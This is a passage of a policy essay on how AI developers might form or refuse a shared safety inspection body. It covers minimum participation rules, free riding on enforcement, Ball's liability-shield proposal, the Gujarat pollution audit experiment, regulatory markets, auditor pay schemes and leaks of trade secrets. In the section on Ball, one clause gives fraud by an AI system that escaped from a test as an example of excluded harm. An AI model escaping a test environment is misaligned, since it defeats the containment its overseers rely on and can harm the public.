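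A company's board might find it hard to justify turning down 5.6 units just because a rival would gain more, but competition gives it a better reason. A rival that saves 20 units on safety can spend them on overtaking the members, so a developer could lose its market over a gap that merely annoyed the students. Developers might therefore reject partial coalitions even more readily than the students did. That would make both a body of all five and no body at all more likely. Kosfeld and colleagues mention the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as a real case. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he didn't think the treaty could succeed without it. A Dutch government advisory council later recommended against following the treaty's criteria too strictly, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified it.

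### Joining only if others join

A developer can avoid joining a coalition that is too small by signing on the condition that *k* others do too. A *minimum participation rule* builds this condition into the agreement, which takes effect only once a set number of parties have signed. If the rule in the example requires all five developers, signing is safe because either everyone signs and gets 32, or the agreement lapses and everyone gets 20. Nobody can get 45.6 by staying out. The race model with voluntary commitments had a rule of this kind for two teams.

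A rule that requires four signatures only guarantees that no developer ends up in a losing coalition of three. Once four have signed, the fifth still does better by staying out.

A rule that all five developers must join may not hold if one refuses. The remaining four would get 20 each under the rule, but could get 25.6 each by dropping it and signing a new agreement among themselves. A developer that expects them to do this will refuse. Kosfeld and colleagues doubt that players who care only about their own payoffs could credibly commit to rejecting every smaller body. The threat to reject a smaller body is more believable when inspection is so expensive or inaccurate that four members would lose by going ahead, but then all five would also gain less by joining.

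Requiring everyone's signature also gives each developer a veto. The veto does no harm if they all want everyone to take care and disagree only about who should pay for it. But a developer that thinks the risk of disaster is very low may prefer that nobody take care, and it loses nothing by blocking the agreement. Requiring fewer signatures removes the veto but brings back the temptation to stay out.

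A count of signatures also ignores differences among real developers. Four small companies could satisfy the rule while the leader, whose care matters most, stays outside. An agreement could name the companies whose signatures it needs, but each of them would then have a veto. The rule also doesn't cover companies founded later, unless the agreement lapses whenever a new competitor refuses to join, which would make it very fragile.

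### Free riding on enforcement

Even if all five developers join, someone has to pay for the inspectors. *Second-order free riding* means enjoying the benefits of enforcement while leaving others to pay for it. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied this problem in experiments published in 1986, in which players could pay into a common fund that punished the lowest contributor. Such a fund makes people contribute more, which benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing into the fund. So a developer can do all of its own safety work and follow every rule while leaving its rivals to pay for inspections.

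Paying in advance makes a threat of punishment more credible, but it also makes the free riding worse. *Sanctioning by Institution, Skepticism of Punisher and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Huhh, 2018) models groups whose members can pay a fixed sum into a punishment fund before anyone decides whether to contribute. That money is lost if nobody free-rides, so cooperators who don't pay always earn more than those who do. As players copy whoever earns more, the payers disappear, and free riders can then take over because there is no fund left to punish them.

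Huhh finds that payers can do better than non-payers if they cooperate more cautiously, with a probability equal to the share of the other members who have also paid. In a group of five with three payers, for example, each payer cooperates half the time. Payers gain an advantage because they hold back part of their own contributions when others haven't paid, while non-paying cooperators still contribute in full. This strategy can spread through a population of free riders, but only if at least two payers appear at once. The punishment also can't be too harsh, because it falls on payers who hold back too. Among developers, this strategy would mean funding an inspector but relaxing one's own safety work until rivals fund it too, which is risky.

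The problem goes away if players can't take part without paying. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2013) models a common project in which everyone who joins pays an entry fee to an institution that punishes free riders. When everyone has to join, moderate penalties lead to either full cooperation or none, depending on how many people cooperate at the start. Cooperation always wins in the long run if people can stay out, because once free riders have ruined the project, people leave to save the fee, and as the project empties, cooperators can start it again. But people who stay out of Sasaki's project get nothing from it, whereas an AI developer outside an inspection body still benefits from it and so has no reason to return.

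Members might also agree to penalise anyone who doesn't pay, as most participants wanted in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) calculates how much members would pay and how closely the institution would have to check on them. The institution publishes who has a good or bad reputation, and people refuse to help those with a bad one. It can't fine anyone, so it resembles a body that inspects but doesn't punish. Members will pay at most what the institution adds to their earnings. If it charges a share of that gain and gives non-payers a bad reputation, members who cooperate but dodge the fee can't spread as long as the chance of catching them exceeds that share. For example, a fee of a quarter of the gain requires more than a one-in-four chance of catching them.

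With five companies, anyone can see who has paid, so this condition is easy to meet. The limit on the fee matters more. It is 12 units for each of the five developers, which is the whole gain from full cooperation, and wrongful punishment lowers the limit. Kessinger and Plotkin assume the fee is compulsory and leave the question of how the institution is founded to political science. Their result therefore explains how a body could keep its members paying, but not why they would agree to start.

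An inspection body could also fund itself by selling its findings. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models monitors that charge users for information about other players' reputations. A monitor can save money by observing less and making up the missing reports. Users can still get reliable monitoring and a cooperative society if they are quick to favour the better monitor and slow to change their own conduct. This funding model depends on keeping the information from people who don't pay. If a safety inspector published its findings, developers that refused to pay could read them for free.

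### Paying for an inspector who might catch you

In *Peers or Police?*, DeAngelo and Gee (2018) tested whether people would fund detection that could expose their own behaviour. They had 272 students in Massachusetts play ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received five tokens per round. Players earned $2 for each token they kept, and each token they contributed paid $1 to every member of the group. Players therefore earned $10 each if nobody contributed and $20 each if everyone contributed all five tokens.

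Players could punish a free rider only after detecting them. In half of the groups, detection was automatic. In the others, each player received an extra dollar and decided whether to spend it on detection. Under peer detection, the dollar bought a two-thirds chance of seeing what one particular neighbour had contributed. Under group detection, players could pledge the dollar to a common agency, which had a two-thirds chance of seeing each of the four members' contributions and showed everyone the results. If any member didn't pledge, the agency did no checks and the others got their money back. The rules didn't allow anyone to punish players who had contributed everything.

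When detection was automatic, players contributed similar amounts under peer detection and under group detection by a common agency. When players had to choose detection, they paid for peer detection 26% of the time, but groups funded the common agency only once in 160 opportunities. Contributions averaged about 2.7 tokens with peer detection and about 1.7 tokens, or 35% less, with group detection.

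The players who contributed least to the group were the least likely to pledge money to the agency. Under peer detection, where players paid to watch each other, free riders paid about as often as generous contributors did. A free rider gains if another player has to contribute more, and paying to watch that player doesn't increase the free rider's own risk of getting caught. DeAngelo and Gee compare the free riders to tax evaders who don't want to fund the tax office but are happy to report other people.

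But most of the agency's failure seems to come from the unanimity rule. Individual players were no less willing to fund the agency, since 34% pledged their dollar to it, while 25% to 28% paid for peer detection. If four players each pledge independently with a probability of 34%, all four pledge about 1.3% of the time, or about twice in 160 rounds.

DeAngelo and Gee conclude from a pilot that the agency would get funding even less often if it needed fewer pledges. In the pilot, 27% of players pledged when the agency needed four pledges, but only 14% did when it needed three. These numbers don't support their conclusion. If players decide independently, at least three out of four pledge about 1% of the time at a rate of 14%, and all four pledge about 0.5% of the time at 27%. The pilot was also small, and the difference between 14% and 27% was not statistically significant. It does suggest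 that some people stop pledging once they think the others can fund the agency without them, which is a weakness of any participation rule that doesn't require everyone.

The groups without an agency earned $14.41 per round, only slightly less than the roughly $14.90 earned with peer detection, because they spent almost nothing on punishment. In a real industry, the public would bear part of the loss from the lower contributions.

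A developer that plans to cut corners could behave similarly. It would gain from testing a rival's public models and exposing their faults, but it would oppose a common inspector with access to its own offices. If the body needed money from every developer to start, this one could block it by refusing to pay. DeAngelo and Gee's results favour a mixed system, in which people watch one another and a central mechanism punishes the worst offender they find. Contributions under this system were about the same whether detection was automatic (2.8 tokens) or voluntary (2.7 tokens). For AI, this could mean a body that acts on complaints from rivals. It would need less funding than a full inspectorate, but rivals can complain only about what they can see, which excludes most of a company's internal testing.

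### Voting on a fixed cost

An inspectorate has to pay its staff even when it catches nobody, and if it deters carelessness well, it will rarely impose a penalty. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) let groups vote for formal sanctions at a cost, informal sanctions that members impose on one another, or no sanctions. Most groups adopted the formal sanctions when these were large enough to deter free riding and cost about 10% of the possible gain from cooperation.

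In the published version of the study, Markussen and colleagues report that people voted for informal sanctions surprisingly often and used them successfully. Their votes also depended on how much the formal sanctions cost. Developers could therefore vote down an expensive inspectorate even if it would make all of them better off. Standard theory predicts instead that groups will choose formal sanctions whenever these cost less than the surplus they make possible. For the five developers, that surplus is 60 units, and 10% of it is 6 units, or 1.2 each.

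These votes bound the whole group, so a member who voted against the sanctions couldn't leave and still benefit from them without paying. The votes are better evidence of how much developers might spend on a body they already belong to than of whether they would join one.

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight

A government can make membership more attractive by regulating non-members more strictly, as laws already in force might come to do, or by offering members something that others can't get. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting members from some lawsuits. A legislature would set up a commission to license private oversight bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Developers could choose whether to submit to one of these bodies, and which. The chosen body would set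 safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. In return, people harmed when a customer misused one of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer for compensation under tort law.

The protection wouldn't apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover claims under other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by a system that escaped from a test. If a developer broke the oversight body's standards, the body could withdraw the protection.

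In the five-developer example, staying out is worth 13.6 units more than joining, however many others have joined. If lawsuits over misuse would cost a non-member more on average than 13.6 units plus the body's fee, and members are safe from them, every developer does better by joining. No developer has to wait for the others, so the scheme needs no minimum coalition or participation rule. It is the only arrangement in this section that makes premise 4 true for a purely selfish developer even when its rivals have already joined.

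Ball also has reasons besides recruitment to limit these lawsuits. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology, with too many uses for its makers to be liable for every misuse. He also argues that under the present system, judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards, and a single bad ruling could delay the industry by months.

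The main objection is that the protection rewards membership rather than safety, since it is worth the same to a developer whether the oversight body is strict or lax. In the example, a developer that contributes all 20 units to safety has a net loss of 13.6, while one that contributes 5 has a net loss of only 3.4. If two bodies set these standards and give the same protection, a developer is 10.2 units better off joining the lax one. It also has less reason to exceed the standard, because it no longer pays for the harm that customers do with its models.

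Ball expects some developers to look for a lenient regulator, so he would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence. All of that body's clients would then lose their protection, which gives each client a reason to avoid a body that lets the others be careless. This could work if the commission noticed lax standards early. But revoking a licence would also punish careful clients, so the commission might be slow to do it, and Ball intends it only for serious misconduct.

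Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that the offer is tempting only while lawsuits remain unpredictable and frightening. If courts learned to treat responsible developers fairly, developers would have less reason to join, so lawmakers who wanted the scheme to succeed would have a reason not to improve liability law. Leicht also argues that enforcement comes too late, because the private bodies cannot stop a dangerous release and can only expose the company to lawsuits afterwards. He doubts that this would deter people who believe their next model will transform the world and make them enormously rich. Lost sales did little to deter teams in the short race either.

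Ball's scheme also falls short of central auditing, because he wants several oversight bodies to compete. He expects competition to keep costs down and improve inspection methods. But a careful developer would learn little about a rival overseen by a different body with different standards. A legislature could get closer to a common inspector by licensing only one body, which would also prevent developers from choosing a more lenient one.

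Victims of misuse would bear part of the cost without having agreed to the arrangement, because those who could have won damages from a developer would lose that right once the developer was certified. Ball suggests weaker versions of this protection. It could apply only to incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Developers would gain less by joining if victims kept more of their rights, and Ball accepts that some companies might then decline to join.

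California's SB 813, which offered a similar exchange, was the first major bill to take up the idea, but a legislative committee had put it on hold by mid-2025, according to The Dispatch. Fathom, a policy organisation, sponsored the bill. Ball held a fellowship there when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views in it were his own.

Certification could also attract developers without taking anything from victims. Ball expects AI companies to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell to large businesses, especially in regulated industries. He thinks a certificate with some government backing may be worth more to them than avoiding a fine. Business customers would have less reason to pay extra for a certificate any company could get, so a developer hoping to win them would have some reason to prefer a strict inspector.

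## How an auditor's incentives affect willingness to submit to it

Business customers would pay more for a strict inspector's certificate than for a lax one's, but they rarely see the inspection, so they have to judge the inspector partly by what it gains from a good report. Developers considering whether to join an inspection body have the same problem. According to the first half of premise 5, they can trust the body not to punish careful developers or favour a rival. Until the body has a record, they have to base that trust mostly on its incentives.

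### Which developers each fault attracts

An inspector can be too lenient towards whoever pays it, find fault with careful companies, or favour one competitor over the others.

Developers can easily accept a lenient inspector. In the five-developer example, an inspector that passes everybody changes nobody's choice, so selfish developers still put nothing into safety and are worse off by the fee. A careless developer may want the inspection anyway, because it can show customers a clean report while still saving on safety. A careful developer gets the same report, so customers can't use it to tell that developer from its careless rivals. All five might join without any of them becoming more careful.

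The risk of wrongful findings mainly deters careful developers. A company that plans to cut corners expects any competent inspector to penalize it, so the risk of a false accusation hardly affects whether it joins. For a careful company, that risk may be the strongest reason not to join. In the Bonn experiment, the authorities that attracted people rarely punished cooperators.

A biased inspector benefits the developer it favours, and the others' reaction depends on how fiercely they compete. If the inspector makes four of the five developers contribute everything and secretly exempts the fifth, the four are still better off than they would be without an inspector. With two secret exemptions, the other three would be worse off than without one.

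Favouritism does more damage in a race, where a safe team with an unsafe rival earns almost nothing. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a team that cares only about its average payoff should accept an inspector if it thinks the chance that the inspector secretly favours its rival is below about 41%. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the favourite, it should accept even an inspector that is certain to be biased, although the gain is small (an average payoff of 31.1 per round, against 30.6 without an inspector). Developers are therefore most likely to refuse when they have a specific reason to expect the inspector to favour a rival, for instance because the rival pays most of the inspector's bills.

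### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on leniency comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

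Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, or about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

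- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report showed.
- Independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

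Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% passed the recheck. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, while the rechecks found only 19% in that range. A plant may have run cleaner on the day of an audit because its managers knew the date in advance, but that wouldn't explain why so many readings were just under the limit.

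Under the old rules, auditors reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit when rechecks showed they were over it. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many violations auditors missed. Under the old rules, about 44% of rechecked readings were over the limit. If auditors almost never reported a violation that wasn't there, they missed about 65% of real violations under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. If an inspector of the five developers had the old detection rate, it would need a penalty of about 39 units to deter a developer from contributing nothing. With the new rate, about 16 units would be enough.

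The improvement wasn't due to better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the results hold when Duflo and colleagues compare the same firm's reports under each set. Firms that knew how to measure pollution had apparently been reporting false numbers because that was what their clients paid for.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and they also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Pollution might have fallen much less if the regulator had ignored the more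 honest reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on one another. Higher pay without rechecks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and rechecks would do little to deter auditors if plants could still rehire a lenient one. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting in the second year.

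Plants didn't avoid the stricter auditors. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 74% under the old ones. In the second year, 70% did so under the new rules and 64% under the old ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. But this is weak evidence about whether companies would accept strict inspection voluntarily. The regulator could close a plant for not submitting an audit, and the plants paid nothing for the new audits because the researchers had raised the money.

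Even lenient audits were unpopular. Industry had sued unsuccessfully to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the reports. Companies resent paying for an audit when they get nothing in return.

AI developers would need a different kind of recheck from the one used for chimneys, where a second laboratory can repeat the measurement with the same method. A second evaluation of an AI model is only another imperfect test, so rechecks would work better for questions about procedure.

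### Regulatory markets

In Gujarat, the state licensed private auditors but left the plants to hire them. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more ambitious version of this arrangement for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators could write rules, monitor companies and penalise violations, and they would compete to develop better methods. The government would audit the regulators.

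Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems at once. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and industry has no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. They are sceptical of leaving the details to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose technical committees are mostly made up of employees of the companies that will use the standards. ISO's main standard for managing AI requires a business to set its own objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but it lets the business decide what counts as fair or safe enough.

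Membership would be compulsory in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, unlike in Ball's scheme. A company couldn't refuse to join, but it could still look for the most lenient regulator, and only government licensing would stop regulators from competing on leniency. In Gujarat, the power to withdraw auditors' certification wasn't enough to prevent leniency. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that regulatory markets will work everywhere. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators.

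### What auditors should be paid for

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market with private regulators to find out when they would invest in doing their job well. The journal version (Bova, 2024) calls them auditors and reaches the same main conclusions.

The auditor moves first and chooses to be good or poor. In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one never does. Good auditing loses 1 unit per company, because the tools and staff cost more than clients will pay, and poor auditing breaks even. The government can't tell the two apart, and a flat subsidy for every auditor doesn't help because poor auditors would still earn 1 unit more than good ones.

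The AI companies see how good the auditor is and then run the two-team race from the earlier model. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only if the auditor is good. If the auditor catches an unsafe company, it must slow to half the safe speed, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

A good auditor can change what companies do by making safe development the better choice, whatever a rival does. At a disaster risk of 0.6, excluding market income, a company with a safe rival and a poor auditor earns about 60 per round by cutting corners and 49 by being safe. With a good auditor, cutting corners earns only about 44. (The payoff printed in Bova omits the speed advantage; including it would change the 44 to 36.) If the rival is unsafe, a company with a good auditor earns 39 by being safe and about 25 by cutting corners.

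To get auditors to be good, the government could pay them a bonus for each unsafe company they catch. Or it could pay every auditor in advance and take the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company, a scheme Bova and colleagues call *vigilant incentives*. The table shows what an auditor earns per company under each scheme when the payment is 1.2 units.

| What the companies do | Bonus, good auditor | Bonus, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
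|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bonuses for catching unsafe companies fail because companies become safe when they see that the auditor is good, which leaves it nobody to catch. The auditor then earns nothing from the tools it paid for, so it stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bonus doesn't solve this. With a bonus of 5 units, a good auditor would earn 2 units per company while all the companies were unsafe, but it would still lose 1 once they became safe.

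Vigilant incentives pay for deterrence instead. An auditor that keeps its companies safe keeps the 1.2 units and has 0.2 left after costs, while a poor auditor has to give the money back. If *g* is the payment and *q* the chance that a poor auditor catches an unsafe company, good auditing pays better in the last row when

*g* > 1 ÷ (1 − *q*²).

With *q* = 0, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of 1 unit. If poor auditors catch half of the unsafe companies, the payment has to exceed 1.33 units, because they then keep the money more often.

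Auditors can still become careless under the scheme. When companies are safe regardless of the auditor, a poor auditor earns 1.2 units and a good one only 0.2, so auditors become careless and unsafe companies return. If companies are unsafe regardless, good auditors also give up, because they keep the payment only 36% of the time. The payment would have to exceed 2.8 units to prevent this.

Bova regards auditors' tendency to give up as partly an advantage, because it occurs mostly where the risk is low and companies gain a lot from speed. In those cases, the companies would earn more in total if nobody slowed them down. A state inspectorate that always did good work would remove all carelessness in the dilemma zone, but it would also slow down companies in low-risk races. Developers that think the risks are low should therefore prefer private auditors to a state inspectorate. The public may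 not share that preference, because this comparison counts only the companies' earnings. When Bova adds harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, over-regulation stops being an important concern.

The model makes audits compulsory, so it can't show whether companies would volunteer for them. But its payoffs suggest what would happen if each company could choose its own auditor. Both earn more when both have good auditors than when both have poor ones, because two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones. But each company earns more with a poor auditor that lets it cut corners, whichever auditor its rival has. If both choose poor auditors, they are back in the original safety dilemma. A shared auditor avoids this because neither company can switch to a poor one on its own.

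Several assumptions make vigilant incentives look easier than they would be. The government has to discover what the auditors missed, so it needs good monitoring of its own. The main version of the model has 50 AI companies that learn by imitation. The benefits are weaker with around ten, which is closer to the number of leading developers. Large companies might also offer auditors more than the government does. Bova and colleagues think many private regulators would be harder to capture than one public body, but a company that chooses its own regulator only has to win over that one.

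The model also has no wrongful findings, because it assumes a good auditor never accuses a safe company. But Bova warns that auditors who depend on bonuses might invent or exaggerate violations once companies have become safe. If evaluators build their reputations and get their next contracts by exposing dangerous models, they have a similar reason to exaggerate.

Vigilant incentives could also lead to false accusations. An auditor that loses its payment for every missed violation but nothing for a false alarm would do best to report anything doubtful. Careful developers would have good reason to refuse such an auditor. Gujarat's second-year fees avoided this problem because they depended on whether a reading matched the recheck, regardless of whether it showed a violation.

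### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

In most of the American proposals, the developer chooses its auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A Connecticut law sets up a pilot with up to five such organisations. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under these frameworks developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient.

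The White House accord on external auditors has even fewer safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications and accreditation that she recommends. That interest might have influenced her choice of remedy, although her description of the gap doesn't depend on it.

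The usual defence of developer-chosen auditors is that inspection needs the developer's cooperation. Most people who understand the most advanced models work at the companies that build them, and Bova notes that serious technical audits are expensive and require similar expertise. He also worries that hostility between auditors and companies would make it harder to agree on the risks, since many advocates of safety work inside the companies. Staff may volunteer information to an auditor they trust that an unwelcome one wouldn't think to ask for.

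This is a good argument for cooperation, but a weaker one for letting the developer choose its auditor. The Gujarat auditors had the same skills under both sets of rules and reported more honestly when the plant hadn't hired them. A membership agreement could require a developer to provide staff, documents and model access to whichever auditor the body sends. The developer could still be slow and unhelpful, which an auditor would find harder to prove than an outright refusal of access. Random assignment also makes less difference when only a few evaluators are qualified.

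The defenders can also argue that customers give companies a reason to choose strict auditors. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more for auditors who will evaluate them favourably, but note that some might pay extra for a prestigious auditor, or need a credible evaluation to win users' trust. That incentive could work if customers knew which auditors were strict. In Gujarat, the main reader of the audit reports was a regulator that already thought they were worthless, so a plant gained nothing by hiring an honest auditor.

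If all five developers paid into a common pool and the body assigned the auditors, no developer could reward its auditor for a good report or dismiss it for a bad one. This would protect developers from one another better than it would protect the public, because developers that control the pool together might still want an inspector that goes easy on all of them, especially if much of the harm would fall on other people.

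AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at stake. An insurer that overlooks a developer's carelessness may have to pay for the accident. One that overestimates a careful developer's risk will charge too much and may lose the customer to another insurer. In principle, this discourages both leniency and wrongful findings, unlike a simple fee. However, an insurer only has an incentive to prevent harm it would have to pay for, so it would have little reason to prevent a disaster so large that the damages exceeded the policy limit or bankrupted it. Those are the accidents that worry many people most. Insurers also have few serious AI accidents on which to base their prices. And a rival developer would learn little from the arrangement unless the insurer published its premiums or findings.

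The last candidate is the state. Stein and Gandhi (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, draw on nine auditing regimes to help decide which parts of advanced AI public bodies should audit and how much capacity they would need. A state auditor doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can act on what it finds. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* says that auditors' recommendations need the backing of a regulatory authority and warns that audits can create false confidence. Apollo evaluates AI models itself, so it benefits from demand for audits, though not from pointing out their limits. The main difficulties for a state auditor are expertise and political pressure. A government that relies on one company's models might also be reluctant to find fault with them.

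The jobs of choosing, paying and checking auditors could be split among different parties. Developers could fund a common pool through a fixed levy, an independent body could assign the auditors, and a government could recheck a random sample of the results. This would resemble the Gujarat system. A careful developer would have more reason to accept it than an inspectorate financed by fines, because the auditor would gain nothing by accusing it, though a developer that wanted a lenient audit would have more reason to refuse.

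Under any of these ways of paying auditors, an auditor could still favour a competitor. An evaluator may hope for future work from one developer, or its staff may want jobs there. The body could require auditors to disclose such ties and let a developer reject an auditor with links to a rival, as long as the developer couldn't keep rejecting auditors until it got a lenient one. The body could also give every member the same tests and the same amount of time, so that developers could at least see whether it treated them alike. If one evaluator has four days with a model, as SecureBio had with Astra, and another has a month with a rival's model, nobody can tell from the two reports which company faced the tougher inspection.

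## What inspection costs a developer: secrets, delay and antitrust risk

An inspector that gives every developer the same tests and the same amount of time can still harm one of them by leaking information about its systems that rivals could use. Under Premise 5, developers can also trust the inspector not to leak secrets. The five-developer example leaves out the harm from leaks, the time inspection takes and the legal risk of agreements between competitors.

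### Why states refuse inspections that would benefit them

States have a similar problem when they try to limit weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries keep paying for arms races when an agreement could save both sides money. A state could prove it isn't secretly cheating by letting inspectors look everywhere, so fear of cheating can't fully explain why. But those inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy in a war.

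In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Let *t* be the probability that monitoring detects the arming. An agreement that relies on inspections has to meet two requirements:

- *Transparency*: *t* must be high enough that the inspected state expects to lose more by cheating than it gains.
- *Security*: *t* must be low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, for instance by attacking.

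No agreement is possible when deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe for the inspected state, unless spies and satellites already detect enough that nobody needs inspections. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

The same conflict can arise among the five developers. Suppose that the inspector never accuses a careful developer and that the members have agreed to a maximum penalty of 20 units. A developer gains 13.6 units by withholding its contribution, so the inspector must catch at least 68% of violations to deter it. Suppose also that access thorough enough to catch every violation would leak the leading developer's secrets, for a loss of 15 units after subtracting what it learns about the others, and that this loss is proportional to the detection rate. Universal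 care is worth 12 units to the leader, so it can accept a detection rate of up to 80%, and any rate from 68% to 80% works.

If the leader's secrets are worth 20 units, it accepts a detection rate of at most 60%, which is too low for an agreement. If the penalty were raised to 30 units, a rate of about 45% would be enough. In general, the leader can join only if its losses from full access would be less than about 88% of the maximum penalty. Developers with equally valuable secrets would gain about as much from one another's leaks as they lost, so the risk of leaks is mainly an obstacle for whoever is ahead. A developer that is behind might even support intrusive inspection in the hope of leaks.

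Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several arms negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries that the programmes had ended. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could track, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors.

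These are interpretations of a few negotiations, not a statistical test. The trade-off should also be milder for companies than for states. A company can sue a rival that steals its secrets, and it doesn't risk invasion. The inspector would be a third party, whereas in the model the rival does the monitoring. However, Iraq's inspectors were international too, and Iraq still expected the United States to exploit their work.

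### Weights, training methods and unreleased capabilities

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when violations are small, quick and easy to disguise, and when the inspected site holds other secrets. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is relatively easy to inspect because the plants are large, slow and few. A ban on turning that material into weapons would be harder to inspect because the work could be done at many military bases and be mistaken for ordinary explosives testing.

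An AI company can easily hide carelessness. It can shorten a test, for example, and leave little trace. Its safety work also shares many of the same staff, computers and documents with its work on making models more capable, so an inspector checking how careful the company was may have to look where its most valuable secrets are. The harm this does depends on the kind of secret.

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for the training. Their theft would be very expensive for the developer, but an inspector seldom needs a copy, because it can test the model on the developer's own machines. The main risk is that each additional person with access gives thieves another way to reach the weights.

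Training methods are harder to protect because an inspector can remember them. It may take a company months to discover a small change in data preparation or model rewards that can be explained in a minute. Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, so they would see these methods. Anthropic would choose those evaluators itself, and it might be less open with a body that also inspects OpenAI and Google.

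Unreleased capabilities are secret for only the few months until the product comes out, but a rival that learned of them in that time would know how far ahead the company is and where to direct its own research. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, such knowledge could also lead a team just behind the leader to take more risks.

Inspecting a developer's procedures reveals less than inspecting its training, because the inspector needs dates, test plans and records of decisions, but does not always need to know how the model was built. A standard for procedures, which is the easiest kind to judge accurately, may therefore also expose the fewest secrets.

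### Ways to inspect without exposing secrets

The simplest way to protect developers' secrets is to bind the inspector to secrecy, as companies do with their accountants and lawyers. The auditor could also bar its staff from working for a member's rival for a year or two after they leave. But an inspector who has seen a better training method can't forget it, and might unintentionally pass it on through a casual suggestion to another company. One organisation with the secrets of five developers would also be an attractive target for hackers.

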